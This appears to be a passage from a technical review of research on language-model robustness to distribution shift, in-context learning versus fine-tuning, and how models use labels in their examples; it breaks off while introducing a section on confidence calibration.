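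The researchers mainly used code-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 that had been the most accurate in their preliminary tests. They compared it with BERT and RoBERTa, language models of 123 to 354 million parameters fine-tuned on the full training sets. The prompts for GPT-3 contained only 8 or 16 random examples from the same sets.

### Five test sets for three kinds of shift

Si and colleagues tested GPT-3 on new domains using MRQA, a collection of reading-comprehension datasets that pair each question with a passage of text. Six datasets, mostly based on encyclopedia articles, news and trivia, provide the examples. Six others provide the test questions, on material such as medical articles, school textbooks and film plots. The score is F1, which here measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

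Two test sets covered small edits. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) introduced AdvGLUE, which was made by running 14 kinds of automated attack on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, and having crowd workers check the results. The attacks are meant to change the text but keep the right answer the same, as when "The ending felt rushed" becomes "The ending felt hurried". *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) introduced Contrast Sets, in which experts made small edits that change the right answer, such as "The ending never felt rushed".

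The last two sets test whether a model relies on misleading word overlap. HANS, by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, asks whether a first sentence implies a second:

> First: The doctor was paid by the actor.
> Second: The doctor paid the actor.

One sentence may not follow from another even if all its content words appear there. A model trained on MNLI, a large dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, can easily learn to answer "yes" whenever the words overlap completely. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI pairs with complete overlap where the correct answer was "yes" and only 261 where it was not. In the HANS test set, the correct answer is "yes" for exactly half of the 30,000 pairs, so a model that always answers "yes" because of the overlap scores 50%.

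PAWS does the same for paraphrases. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) gives the example of "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which share all their words but differ in meaning. Models trained on earlier paraphrase data got less than 40% of PAWS right, and adding PAWS pairs to their training raised this to 85%, so the models could learn the distinction but had not learned it from the earlier data. Si and colleagues took the prompt examples for their PAWS test from QQP, a set of question pairs with the same weakness as that earlier data.

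### Smaller gaps, mostly with higher accuracy

The table gives F1 for MRQA and accuracy in % for the rest. "Original" means data like the examples.

| Test | GPT-3 original | GPT-3 shifted | GPT-3 gap | RoBERTa original | RoBERTa shifted | RoBERTa gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRQA | 79.8 | 77.2 | 2.6 | 81.6 | 62.1 | 19.5 |
| AdvGLUE | 84.2 | 69.3 | 14.9 | 91.7 | 51.7 | 40.0 |
| Contrast Set (yes/no questions) | 85.5 | 80.0 | 5.5 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 |
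| MNLI to HANS | 77.6 | 75.3 | 2.3 | 89.1 | 77.1 | 12.0 |
| QQP to PAWS | 83.5 | 73.7 | 9.8 | 89.0 | 39.5 | 49.5 |

RoBERTa did better on all five original sets, and GPT-3 did better on four of the five shifted ones. Part of the difference in their gaps between original and shifted scores comes from RoBERTa's training on thousands of questions from the original data, which gave it an advantage there that it could lose on the shifted sets. GPT-3 had seen only a handful of those questions, so it had less advantage to lose. The shifted scores are therefore better evidence of GPT-3's robustness than the gaps are.

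GPT-3's lead also depends on which fine-tuned model it is compared with. On MRQA's new domains, the best fine-tuned system, based on Google's T5, scored 71.7, which cuts the lead from 15 points to 5.5. On AdvGLUE, the stronger fine-tuned model DeBERTa averaged 62.1% and was within a point of GPT-3 on two of the five tasks.

Si and colleagues scored the Contrast Sets leniently, reporting accuracy on single items. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* proposes a stricter measure, contrast consistency, which counts a group of related items as passed only if the model gets every item right. A model that gets 80% of items right, with independent errors, would pass only 41% of groups of four. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) later reported that contrast sets still exposed major weaknesses, although some other popular robustness tests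 had become outdated.

### Examples from the right domain did not help

Si and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on MRQA's new domains with examples from those domains, and it again scored 77.2. The six scores they print for the original examples actually average 77.9, but by either figure, matching the examples to the domain didn't improve the score. Mismatched examples therefore don't explain the drop of about two points from the original datasets. More likely, the new questions were slightly harder for GPT-3.

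Although the averages were equal, results differed between datasets. With examples from the original domains, GPT-3 scored 3.6 points higher on English exams and 1.7 points lower on a set of questions about relations between entities. Each condition used a fixed set of eight examples, and GPT-3 was sensitive to the choice of examples, so differences of this size may be due to chance. Si and colleagues suggest that the model uses the examples mainly to identify the task, and less to learn what the inputs will look like.

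### HANS: a smaller gap and lower accuracy

GPT-3's accuracy fell about a fifth as much as RoBERTa's between the original data and HANS. RoBERTa was still more accurate on both, so it would be the better choice for this task.

The small gap between GPT-3's raw accuracy on MNLI and HANS understates its loss, because MNLI normally has three possible answers and HANS has two, so guessing scores higher on HANS. With accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0, GPT-3 fell from 0.66 on MNLI to 0.51 on HANS, and RoBERTa fell from 0.84 to 0.54. GPT-3's loss is still smaller than RoBERTa's, but it is no longer close to zero.

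The breakdown by type of overlap shows that GPT-3 had not entirely escaped the shortcut:

| Type of overlap | Example where the answer is "no" | GPT-3 when the answer is "yes" | GPT-3 when the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 87.9 | 96.9 |
| Unbroken run of words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 84.0 | 53.7 |
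| Complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 87.2 | 42.2 |

GPT-3 did very well when the second sentence reordered words from the first. When the second sentence was a whole clause copied from the first, GPT-3 wrongly accepted the inference more than half the time. Si and colleagues think this bias most likely came from pre-training, since GPT-3 had only sixteen examples to learn it from, but they did not test this.

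### Prompting alone does not explain the robustness

Si and colleagues say that they do not know whether the small gaps come from prompting, the training data, the training objective or the architecture. One of their own side experiments narrows this down. They repeated the PAWS test with fewer examples and with other versions of GPT-3:

| Model | Examples | QQP | PAWS | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
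| code-davinci-002 | 4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | −2.3 |
| code-davinci-002 | 16 | 83.5 | 73.7 | 9.8 |
| text-davinci-001 | 16 | 72.4 | 42.4 | 30.0 |
| text-curie-001 | 16 | 40.1 | 32.1 | 8.0 |

With 175 billion parameters and 16 examples, text-davinci-001 scored only 42.4% on PAWS, barely more than the fine-tuned RoBERTa. Few-shot prompting of a very large model is therefore not enough to make it robust. How OpenAI trained code-davinci-002 probably matters a great deal. The smallest model, text-curie-001, has a smaller gap between its two scores than code-davinci-002 with 16 examples, but only because it did badly on both tests.

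Going from 4 to 16 QQP examples raised code-davinci-002's accuracy on QQP by 5 points and lowered it on PAWS by 7. The additional pairs may have taught the model to rely more on word overlap. The changes could also be due to chance in which pairs were drawn.

GPT-3's small gaps may also partly reflect memory of the test questions, as these datasets were public. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, point out that nobody outside the developers can tell which datasets are new to such a model. They regard only a shift in time as certain, where the test data appeared after the model's training data was collected. Memory does not easily explain why text-davinci-001 did so badly on PAWS, unless the two models' training data differed in whether it included the PAWS questions.

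### Comparing the methods on more equal terms

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, dealt with the problem that gaps depend on the original score. They tested more than 350 models on 16 question-answering datasets, with the Wikipedia-based SQuAD as the original data. Across the fine-tuned models, the score on SQuAD predicted the average score on the other 15 datasets quite well. They could therefore ask how far a model exceeds that prediction, which they call effective robustness:

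$$\text{effective robustness} = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}})$$

Here $\beta$ is the score on shifted data that the trend among fully fine-tuned models predicts. Suppose fine-tuned models that score 80 on SQuAD typically score 60 on the shifted data. A prompted model that scores 80 on SQuAD and 68 on the shifted data then has an effective robustness of 8 points. Because the measure compares models with the same SQuAD score, a poor model doesn't get a good result just because its score has little room to fall.

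Prompted models, with or without examples, had higher effective robustness than fully fine-tuned ones. In absolute terms, though, the best fine-tuned model scored over ten points higher on SQuAD than the best prompted model and about the same on the other datasets. When GPT-style models were fine-tuned on small numbers of examples, their effective robustness fell as the number rose from 16 to 1,024.

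The prompted models were still often much larger than the fine-tuned ones. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) argue in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that, because of this difference, Si and colleagues' result holds for the models compared but doesn't show that one method is more robust than the other. They tested both methods with the same OPT models, an open family of 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and the same number of examples, usually 16. They took the examples from MNLI or RTE, a smaller dataset of the same kind, and tested the models on the HANS pairs with reordered words.

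Fine-tuning generalised about as well as prompting and often better. With examples from RTE, a fine-tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters did about as well on HANS as a prompted model with 30 billion. On PAWS, most fine-tuned and prompted models did no better than a model that always gives the most common answer, so that test could not distinguish the two methods.

Some of fine-tuning's advantage came from how Mosbach and colleagues chose which version of a model to keep from each training run. In their main results, they chose the version that scored best on the shifted data, which requires labelled examples of the shift. When they chose by the score on the original data instead, fine-tuning led on HANS by 8 to 11 points at 13 billion parameters, but the two methods were within 2 points of each other at 30 billion. In the Pythia family, the fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter model chosen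 this way led by 6 points. So fine-tuning's lead does not depend entirely on using shifted data to choose the version, though it may shrink in larger models. Fifty labelled examples of the shifted data were enough to pick out a good version.

### BOSS: harder shifts and newer models

Yuan and colleagues thought many earlier tests were too easy because the new data closely resembled the old, as with two sets of film reviews. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one original dataset and three shifted ones. They chose shifted datasets that came from different sources, had little similarity in meaning to the original, and greatly reduced a fine-tuned model's accuracy. For sentiment, the original data are Amazon reviews and the shifted data are tweets, film reviews and sentences written to fool a model.

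Small fine-tuned models beat OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with examples on all five original datasets. The prompted model won on 9 of the 15 shifted ones. Its largest gains were in sentiment and question answering, while in finding names of people, places and organisations it lost on every dataset, original or shifted. These scores (accuracy for sentiment, F1 for the others) show how much the result depends on the task:

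| Task and dataset | Fine-tuned small model | text-davinci-003 with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Amazon (original) | 90.9 | 84.6 |
| Sentiment, tweets | 49.9 | 68.9 |
| Names, Wikipedia (original) | 79.9 | 48.6 |
| Names, news stories | 69.1 | 57.1 |
| Questions, Wikipedia (original) | 93.1 | 82.3 |
| Questions, quiz-show archive | 37.5 | 69.6 |

BOSS compares the GPT models with BERT-sized models, so it has the same size imbalance as the study by Si and colleagues, but it supports their finding about the source of the examples. For text-davinci-003, examples from the original data usually worked as well as examples from the shifted data, or slightly better. Question answering was the exception. On questions about CNN articles, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 50.4 with the original examples and 56.6 with examples from the CNN set. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the questions' style and length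 differ more between those datasets, so matching examples give the model more useful instructions.

Examples in the prompt can also lower a model's accuracy on data unlike them. Without examples, the open model LLaMA-7B correctly classified 67.7% of ordinary online comments as toxic or not, and 43.7% of a set altered by adversarial attacks. With ordinary comments as examples, its accuracy rose to 89.7% on the ordinary set but fell to 20.2% on the altered one. A model can therefore pick up a pattern that fails on other data even when its weights do not change.

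### Facts that a model has to turn around

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) removed the difference in size and most of the risk that the model was recalling answers from memory. They invented facts, many with nonsense words, and either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on them or placed them in its prompt. For example, the model had to infer from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp.

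Prompting outperformed fine-tuning most on descriptions of fictional celebrities. The model learned facts in the form "name, then description" and had to pick the name that matched a description. It was right nearly every time with the facts in the prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning, because it tended to pick names that had been the right completions in training. Prompting also did better on syllogisms and, by a smaller but still clear margin, on nonsense-word reversals.

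On a richer set of facts about 110 invented categories, prompting did moderately better than fine-tuning overall, but almost no better when the model was given only a category's parent and had to infer the rest. Fine-tuning improved greatly, and often beat prompting, when Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out inferences from the facts and added them to the training data. The original data already contained this information, but ordinary fine-tuning had not made it usable in the other direction.

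Unlike few-shot prompts, the prompts in these experiments held whole training sets, or an eighth of the largest ones, and most of the items were facts to reason from. A model that can reverse a statement in its prompt may still fail to infer a new labelling rule from eight solved cases. The study also used only one model, and a preliminary test suggested that nonsense names make prompting look worse than realistic ones do.

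### Why the comparisons disagree

By 2026 the evidence on fine-tuning versus prompting was still mixed. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, attribute much of the disagreement to unequal conditions. Studies that favoured fine-tuning often used different models or numbers of examples for the two methods, and several that favoured prompting, including Awadalla and colleagues' study, stopped fine-tuning after one to five passes through the data.

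To control these conditions, Ghosh and colleagues used artificial languages, whose strings of symbols are generated by fixed grammar rules. The strings cannot have appeared in any model's original training data, and a program can check whether a string obeys the rules. They gave 18 open models, of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, between 1 and 1,024 strings, either in the prompt or as training data for up to 50 passes. Then they tested whether each model assigned higher probabilities to new grammatical strings than to ungrammatical ones made by adding, deleting or replacing symbols in grammatical strings.

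Fine-tuning generally did better than prompting on strings from the same language. On strings from a different language, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only if its rules were close to those of the first. Prompting results also varied much more between models and could change when the language used different symbols. When the same team tested both methods on MNLI, however, fine-tuning generalised better, as Mosbach and colleagues had found. Equal performance on artificial grammars therefore does not show how the methods will compare on ordinary text, where the models bring knowledge from pre-training.

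A single generalisation gap is also hard to interpret because closeness to the examples matters. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) criticises the usual division into familiar and unfamiliar data because it hides how performance declines with distance. It proposes testing a model at three distances from each training example: the same problem in another language, the same problem with a different story, and a different problem from the same category. MRQA and PAWS have no such common scale, so GPT-3's gaps of 2.6 points on MRQA and 9.8 on PAWS do not show which kind of shift it handles better.

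## Wrong labels and unfamiliar tasks: what a model learns from its examples

Si and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 used its examples mainly to identify the task, because examples from the wrong domain worked as well as examples from the right one. Other researchers tested this idea directly by giving models wrong labels or tasks that could not have been in their training data.

On one account, task recognition, a model already knows from pre-training how to judge the sentiment of a review, and the examples only show that the user wants sentiment. On the other, task learning, the model works out from the examples which inputs go with which labels. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, put the difference formally. If a model only recognises tasks, its predictions do not depend on which label belongs to which input:

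$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

On the left, the model has the labelled reviews. On the right, it has a pile of reviews and a separate pile of labels.

The accounts can be told apart by tampering with the labels. Suppose a model gets 90% of film reviews right when its examples have correct labels. If it worked purely in one way or the other, its accuracy on the usual labels would be:

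| Labels in the examples | Recognition only | Learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 90% |
| Random | 90% | 50% |
| All flipped | 90% | 10% |
| "Foo" and "bar" for negative and positive | 50% | 90% |

In the last row, the right answer is "foo" or "bar", and only the pairs show which is which.

The accounts also predict different kinds of generalisation. If a model only recognises tasks, its skill comes from pre-training, so the source of the examples should matter little. Extra examples should soon stop helping, and the model should fail at a task unlike anything in pre-training. If a model learns from the example pairs, it can take on new tasks and benefit from more examples, but it can also learn accidental patterns that don't hold in other data.

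A model that only recognises tasks from its pre-training could still handle a wide range of prompts. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, modelled pre-training text as a mixture of many hidden tasks. They proved that, under mild assumptions, a model can pick up any of these tasks efficiently from examples in a prompt, even if the prompt looks very different from the pre-training text. The proof does not cover tasks outside the mixture.

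### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six language models, from a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt contained 16 examples, with either correct labels or labels drawn at random from the task's set. The researchers obtained answers in two ways. The direct method picks the label most probable given the input, and the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable.

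Random labels lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other changes to the examples did more harm. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated corpus reduced scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words reduced the direct method's scores by 5 to 16. Examples that did not pair inputs with labels were about as useful as no examples, or worse. The models therefore seemed to rely on the kind of text, the set of possible labels and the layout.

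The damage from unrelated sentences is compatible with Si and colleagues' finding, because their mismatched examples came from other datasets but were still real questions with real answers.

Min and colleagues concluded that these models learn from a prompt in a broad sense, since they adapt to the format and the label set and become more accurate, but that they do not learn new tasks in the narrower sense of capturing the link between inputs and labels.

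However, random labels are a weak test of whether a model uses labels. With two labels, about half of the random ones are correct, so the examples neither support the usual rule nor contradict it. A model could follow consistent labels when it has them and fall back on its prior knowledge when it doesn't. The small drop shows that correct labels are often unnecessary, but not that models ignore labels. When Min and colleagues made all the labels wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points in classification, though it still did better than with no examples.

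*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) objects that the averages hide large differences between datasets. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels. In a straight-line fit across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by an average of about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong, or 31 points from all correct to all wrong. Where labels seemed to make little difference, the models often barely beat guessing even with correct labels, so they had little accuracy to lose. The channel method and the "N/A" correction of Zhao and colleagues both reduced the effect of wrong labels.

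A model's confidence can also change without a change in its accuracy. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label test with LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, using every number of examples that fit in the prompt. They measured the log likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability a model gives the right label. For the largest Llama 2, random labels lowered it by 0.51 on film reviews and 0.80 on news topics, which means the geometric mean of that probability fell to 60% and 45% of its former value, respectively.

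The Falcon models' predictions on film reviews also became less certain with random labels, though accuracy changed little for most of these models. Lower certainty is a sensible response to contradictory evidence, and measuring accuracy alone would miss it. Kossen and colleagues add that Min and colleagues used only 16 examples, while the damage from random labels grows with more examples, and that Min and colleagues tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters.

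### Flipped labels and meaningless labels

Flipped labels are a stronger test because they contradict what the model has already learned. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested them on OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, and on Google's PaLM and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. The prompts had 16 examples per class. The test questions kept their correct labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score below 50%.

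Small models hardly changed their answers when the labels in their examples were flipped. With all labels flipped, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, from the InstructGPT family, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%, so if right and wrong answers were equally likely to reverse, the model reversed about 84% of them. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while that of the largest GPT-3 model fell only to the level of guessing.

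The same researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, which suggests the small models had been relying on the labels' meanings. On the inference task RTE, two earlier Codex models were near chance, while code-davinci-002 scored above 80%.

Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern on 16 datasets with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew or the number of examples rose. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With numbers as labels, only large models improved as examples were added. This suggests that small models can recognise a task, but that learning which inputs go with which labels takes a larger model.

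Learning that "foo" means negative is still a small step for a model that can already judge sentiment. With two classes, the model only has to work out which name goes with which class, and one clear example could be enough. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they call task learning may be an advanced form of recognition.

Kossen and colleagues created a new task by taking private messages between two of the paper's authors and asking Llama 2 who had written each one. The messages could not have been in the training data, so the model had to learn the two writing styles from the prompt. Models of all sizes did better than guessing, and larger models did better than smaller ones. This is good evidence of some learning from the labelled examples, although the model may already have had a general idea of what distinguishes writers.

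Kossen and colleagues found that prior knowledge still limited what the models learned. When the labels contradicted it, performance levelled off before the models fully adopted the new rule. Extra instructions helped but did not solve the problem. The models also gave more weight to examples near the end of the prompt, so old and new rules in the same prompt did not have equal influence.

Size is only part of the explanation. OpenAI had not published the sizes of text-davinci-002 or the Codex models, and their training differed from GPT-3's. The PaLM models differ only in size, so comparing them gives better evidence of its effect. Instruction tuning had mixed effects. It made Flan-PaLM better with "foo" and "bar", but no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance with flipped labels. Text-davinci-002 followed flipped labels readily, so the details of the further training probably matter.

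Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, examined whether models infer rules of sentence structure that also hold for new kinds of sentences. Pre-training data and the type of further training explained more of the differences between models than size did. Models trained on code generalised better. Code-davinci-002, which was unusually robust in Si and colleagues' tests, belongs to a family trained on code.

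### Linear regression as a test case

Nobody can list everything a model has already learned before it attempts an ordinary language task. Researchers therefore also train small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, from scratch on mathematical functions. They can then choose which functions appear in training and test the model on others.

Suppose a hidden rule multiplies two input numbers by two weights and adds the results. If the weights are (2, −1), the input (1, 0) gives 2, (0, 1) gives −1 and (3, 2) gives 4. The first two inputs and outputs serve as examples, and the model has to predict the third output.

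Least squares, the standard method for such problems, finds the weights that best fit the examples, or the smallest such weights if several fit equally well. After one example, it estimates (2, 0) and predicts 6. After two, it has the right weights and predicts 4. A model that can only recognise rules from its training, which contained just (2, 1) and (1, −1), instead picks whichever of those two fits the examples better.

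| Hidden weights | Examples | Right answer | Recognition | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), familiar | 1 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| (2, −1), new | 1 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| (2, −1), new | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Recognition gets the familiar rule right after one example, when least squares is still wrong. But recognition gets the new rule wrong however many examples it receives, because the right weights are not among its options. Strong expectations therefore reduce the number of examples a model needs on familiar tasks, but make it unreliable on distant ones.

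Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on linear rules with 20 weights. Each training prompt used new random weights and inputs. They measured the model's squared error, scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of 1. With 20 examples, enough for least squares to find the exact rule, the transformer's error was 0.02, and with 40 examples it was 0.0006.

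Memorisation cannot explain this result. Training included 32 million sets of weights, but using the set closest to a new rule would still give an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues then trained a model on only 10,000 sets of weights and obtained a similar error, although the closest set would now give an error of about 0.5.

A model limited to the 10,000 training rules could identify any of them from a single exact example, after which least squares would still have an average error of 0.95. On new rules, the model's error would stay at about 0.5 or higher, while least squares would reach zero error after 20 examples. The transformer's low error means that 10,000 training rules were varied enough for it to learn a general method. That number applies to this network and this family of rules, and we can infer little from it about how varied ordinary text must be.

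### When the functions or inputs change

Garg and colleagues' transformer also handled noisy examples and test inputs from a different region than the examples. Its error rose little when they doubled the size of the test input, but grew slowly beyond that. The error of exact least squares would not grow with input size once it had found the weights, so the transformer had learned something close to least squares only within a certain range.

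Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, compared transformers with a simpler network on the same kind of problem. Both learned from examples when the test data resembled the training data. Transformers performed better under mild shifts, but both got worse under severe ones. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (2025) also uses out-of-distribution tests to argue that a transformer can match the results of least squares on familiar data without carrying out the method.

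A model trained on several kinds of task may again rely on recognition, this time to choose between those kinds. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, found that such a model tends to apply whichever function from pre-training gives a low error on the new problem. The recognising model in the table does much the same when it switches from (2, 1) to (1, −1). A model that works this way can do well on a new task if one of its old functions is close to the right one, and badly otherwise.

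Task recognition and task learning may also compete while a model trains, so more pre-training need not improve both. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both abilities at different points in pre-training and found that models learned less well from prompts when the competition was stronger. Adaptively combining two small models gave better results than one model more than twice as large.

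### De Wynter's test on formal languages

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested four full-sized language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) on tasks with almost no ordinary language. Simple programs generated the data for nine tasks, and prompts contained up to 100 examples. The main experiments collected 1.89 million predictions from each model.

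For each task, the table shows the accuracy, averaged over models, of the best combination of prompt and number of examples. Guessing scores about 50% on all but the last task. De Wynter mislabelled 5% of the data to expose memorisation, so a model that had truly learned a task would score at most about 95%. The last column gives the best accuracy among three traditional methods, including decision trees, trained on 2,000 examples.

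| Task | Language models | Traditional method |
|---|---|---|
| Does a string contain "abcabb"? | 94 | 87 |
| Does a path visit every point of a graph exactly once? | 89 | – |
| Is a vending machine's final balance right? | 81 | 84 |
| Does a string have an even number of zeros? | 80 | 95 |
| Do some moves join two parts of a maze path? | 77 | – |
| Do some operations turn one string into another? | 73 | 72 |
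| Do some moves lead out of a maze? | 63 | – |
| Is one string the reverse of another? | 61 | 72 |
| Work out the vending machine's final balance | 16 | – |

Scores on the two closely related maze tasks differed by 14 points. Scores on the two vending-machine tasks differed even more, though only one of those tasks required a number as the answer. Success on one task was therefore a poor guide to success on a similar one.

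Accuracy generally rose with more examples, and most tasks peaked at 50 or 100. De Wynter tested prompts with 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 examples and fitted straight lines to the results. The spreads printed beside the slopes suggest that each slope is the average change from one of these settings to the next. If so, accuracy rose by 8.3 points per step with examples alone, 4.4 with a description of the task, and 3.3 with chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out intermediate steps. Differences between models also shrank. Some of the rise came from models learning to answer in the required format, since de Wynter counted unreadable answers as wrong.

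In another test, de Wynter replaced the words of the task description with random ones. With 100 examples, the models still averaged 80% on counting zeros, as high as with the best ordinary prompt. On the task with string operations, they reached only 56%, compared with 73% for the best ordinary prompt. So for some tasks the examples were enough by themselves. The models could not have recognised these tasks from their descriptions, although they may have seen similar puzzles in training.

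De Wynter also found that reordering the examples barely changed average accuracy. This is compatible with the early results on GPT-3 because Zhao and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied between fixed orders, while De Wynter drew a new order for every call, which averages over good and bad orders.

### Why chain-of-thought prompts lost more under shift

To create a shift, de Wynter changed the probabilities in the programs that generated the test data, in four steps of increasing size. The examples in the prompt stayed as they were. Read in the same way as before, the slopes give these approximate losses from no shift to the largest:

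| Prompt | Change per step | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | −0.4 | −2 |
| Description and examples | −0.5 | −2 |
| Automatically optimised instructions | −0.5 | −2 |
| Chain of thought | −1.4 | −6 |
| Chain of thought, GPT-4o only | −2.7 | −11 |

De Wynter calls in-context learning brittle under distribution shift, but most prompts lost only about two points on average. These averages include tasks on which the models were already near chance, so their scores could not drop much. Chain-of-thought prompts did clearly worse, especially with GPT-4o.

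De Wynter's explanation is that chain-of-thought prompts adapt the model more closely to the examples, including accidental regularities that disappear when the data change. Consistent with this, GPT-4o's accuracy with chain of thought fell by 1.3 points per step on data with random labels, which contain no rule to learn, compared with 2.7 in the main experiment. However, accuracy on random labels was already low, so it had less room to fall.

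Unreadable answers may account for much of the difference. Across all tests, chain-of-thought accuracy averaged 46% when unreadable answers were counted as wrong and 56% when they were left out. Accuracy with a plain description averaged 53% and 56%. Once de Wynter left out the unreadable answers, the extra sensitivity of chain of thought was hard to see.

The shifted data were often longer as well as different. In the reversal task, the average string grew from 86 characters to 567. A model that works through a longer string step by step has to write more, so it has more chances to make a mistake or reach the 1,024-token limit. Some of the loss in performance may therefore come from trouble finishing the procedure, even where the model had the right rule.

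The conclusion that in-context learning is a weak form of learning also depends on how de Wynter defines learning. The definition starts from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard mathematical framework in which a learner must, with high probability, keep its error below a chosen limit. PAC learning usually assumes that the training and test examples come from the same distribution, but de Wynter requires the limit to hold on other distributions too. That is a reasonable test of robustness, but a method can fail it and still have learned the original task. The traditional methods also got worse when the distribution changed on every task where de Wynter tried them, except counting zeros.

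### From toy tasks to ordinary language

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on millions of regression problems, and its predictions were nearly perfect. A language model trains on text, which may never reward it for learning to solve such problems. Wei and colleagues gave Codex models 32 labelled examples, each consisting of 16 numbers, and asked on which side of a hidden threshold a new example fell. The largest model beat guessing by 19 percentage points and the smaller ones by at most 9. Classification and regression scores are not directly comparable, but even the largest Codex model fell far short of Garg and colleagues' much smaller transformer.

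Some researchers have tried to narrow the gap between simplified experiments and models trained on text. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) proposes a task between regression problems and natural text, in which models infer the rules of an artificial language from sample strings. In *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, Chan and colleagues (2025) started from a simplified model of when a network relies on its prompt and when it relies on knowledge stored in its weights. A full transformer behaved similarly on the same simplified data. Fine-tuning a large language model on different collections of prompts could also produce both behaviours, so the balance between them is not limited to toy networks.

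The evidence favours a mixture of the two accounts. Niu and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm. On familiar tasks such as film reviews, models probably rely mostly on recognising the task, and a few examples are enough. Labels matter more when the task is new or its labels are unusual, and stronger models make more use of them.

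De Wynter's figures may underestimate how well models perform on ordinary language, because the tasks deliberately removed the knowledge that models usually use. Training on millions of reviews helps a model interpret "rushed" before it sees any examples, but nothing comparable helps it with an arbitrary string of symbols. The same knowledge hurts performance when a user wants a rule that contradicts it, as the results with flipped labels showed.

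De Wynter left out reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering. De Wynter expects them to do better on these tasks but to remain sensitive to shift and uneven across related tasks. The results from the four models tested are not enough to show whether this is right, particularly because the limits on answer length (1,024 tokens for chain of thought and three for every other prompt) affected those results.

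## Two tests from 2022 of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

A prompt can change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy, as the tests with random labels showed. Two studies from 2022 measured confidence directly. Si and colleagues scored GPT-3's free-form answers to factual questions and found that extra examples raised accuracy without reliably improving calibration. Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with questions answered with a single letter and found that examples improved calibration.

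### Two scores for a free-form answer

Si and colleagues gave code-davinci-002 solved examples but no reference text, and tested it on three datasets. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, TriviaQA contains quiz questions, and HotpotQA contains questions that take at least two steps of reasoning. They counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched a reference answer.

One of their two confidence scores was the length-normalised token probability. For an answer with the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is

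$$\mathrm{conf} = P(w_1 w_2 \dots w_N)^{1/N},$$

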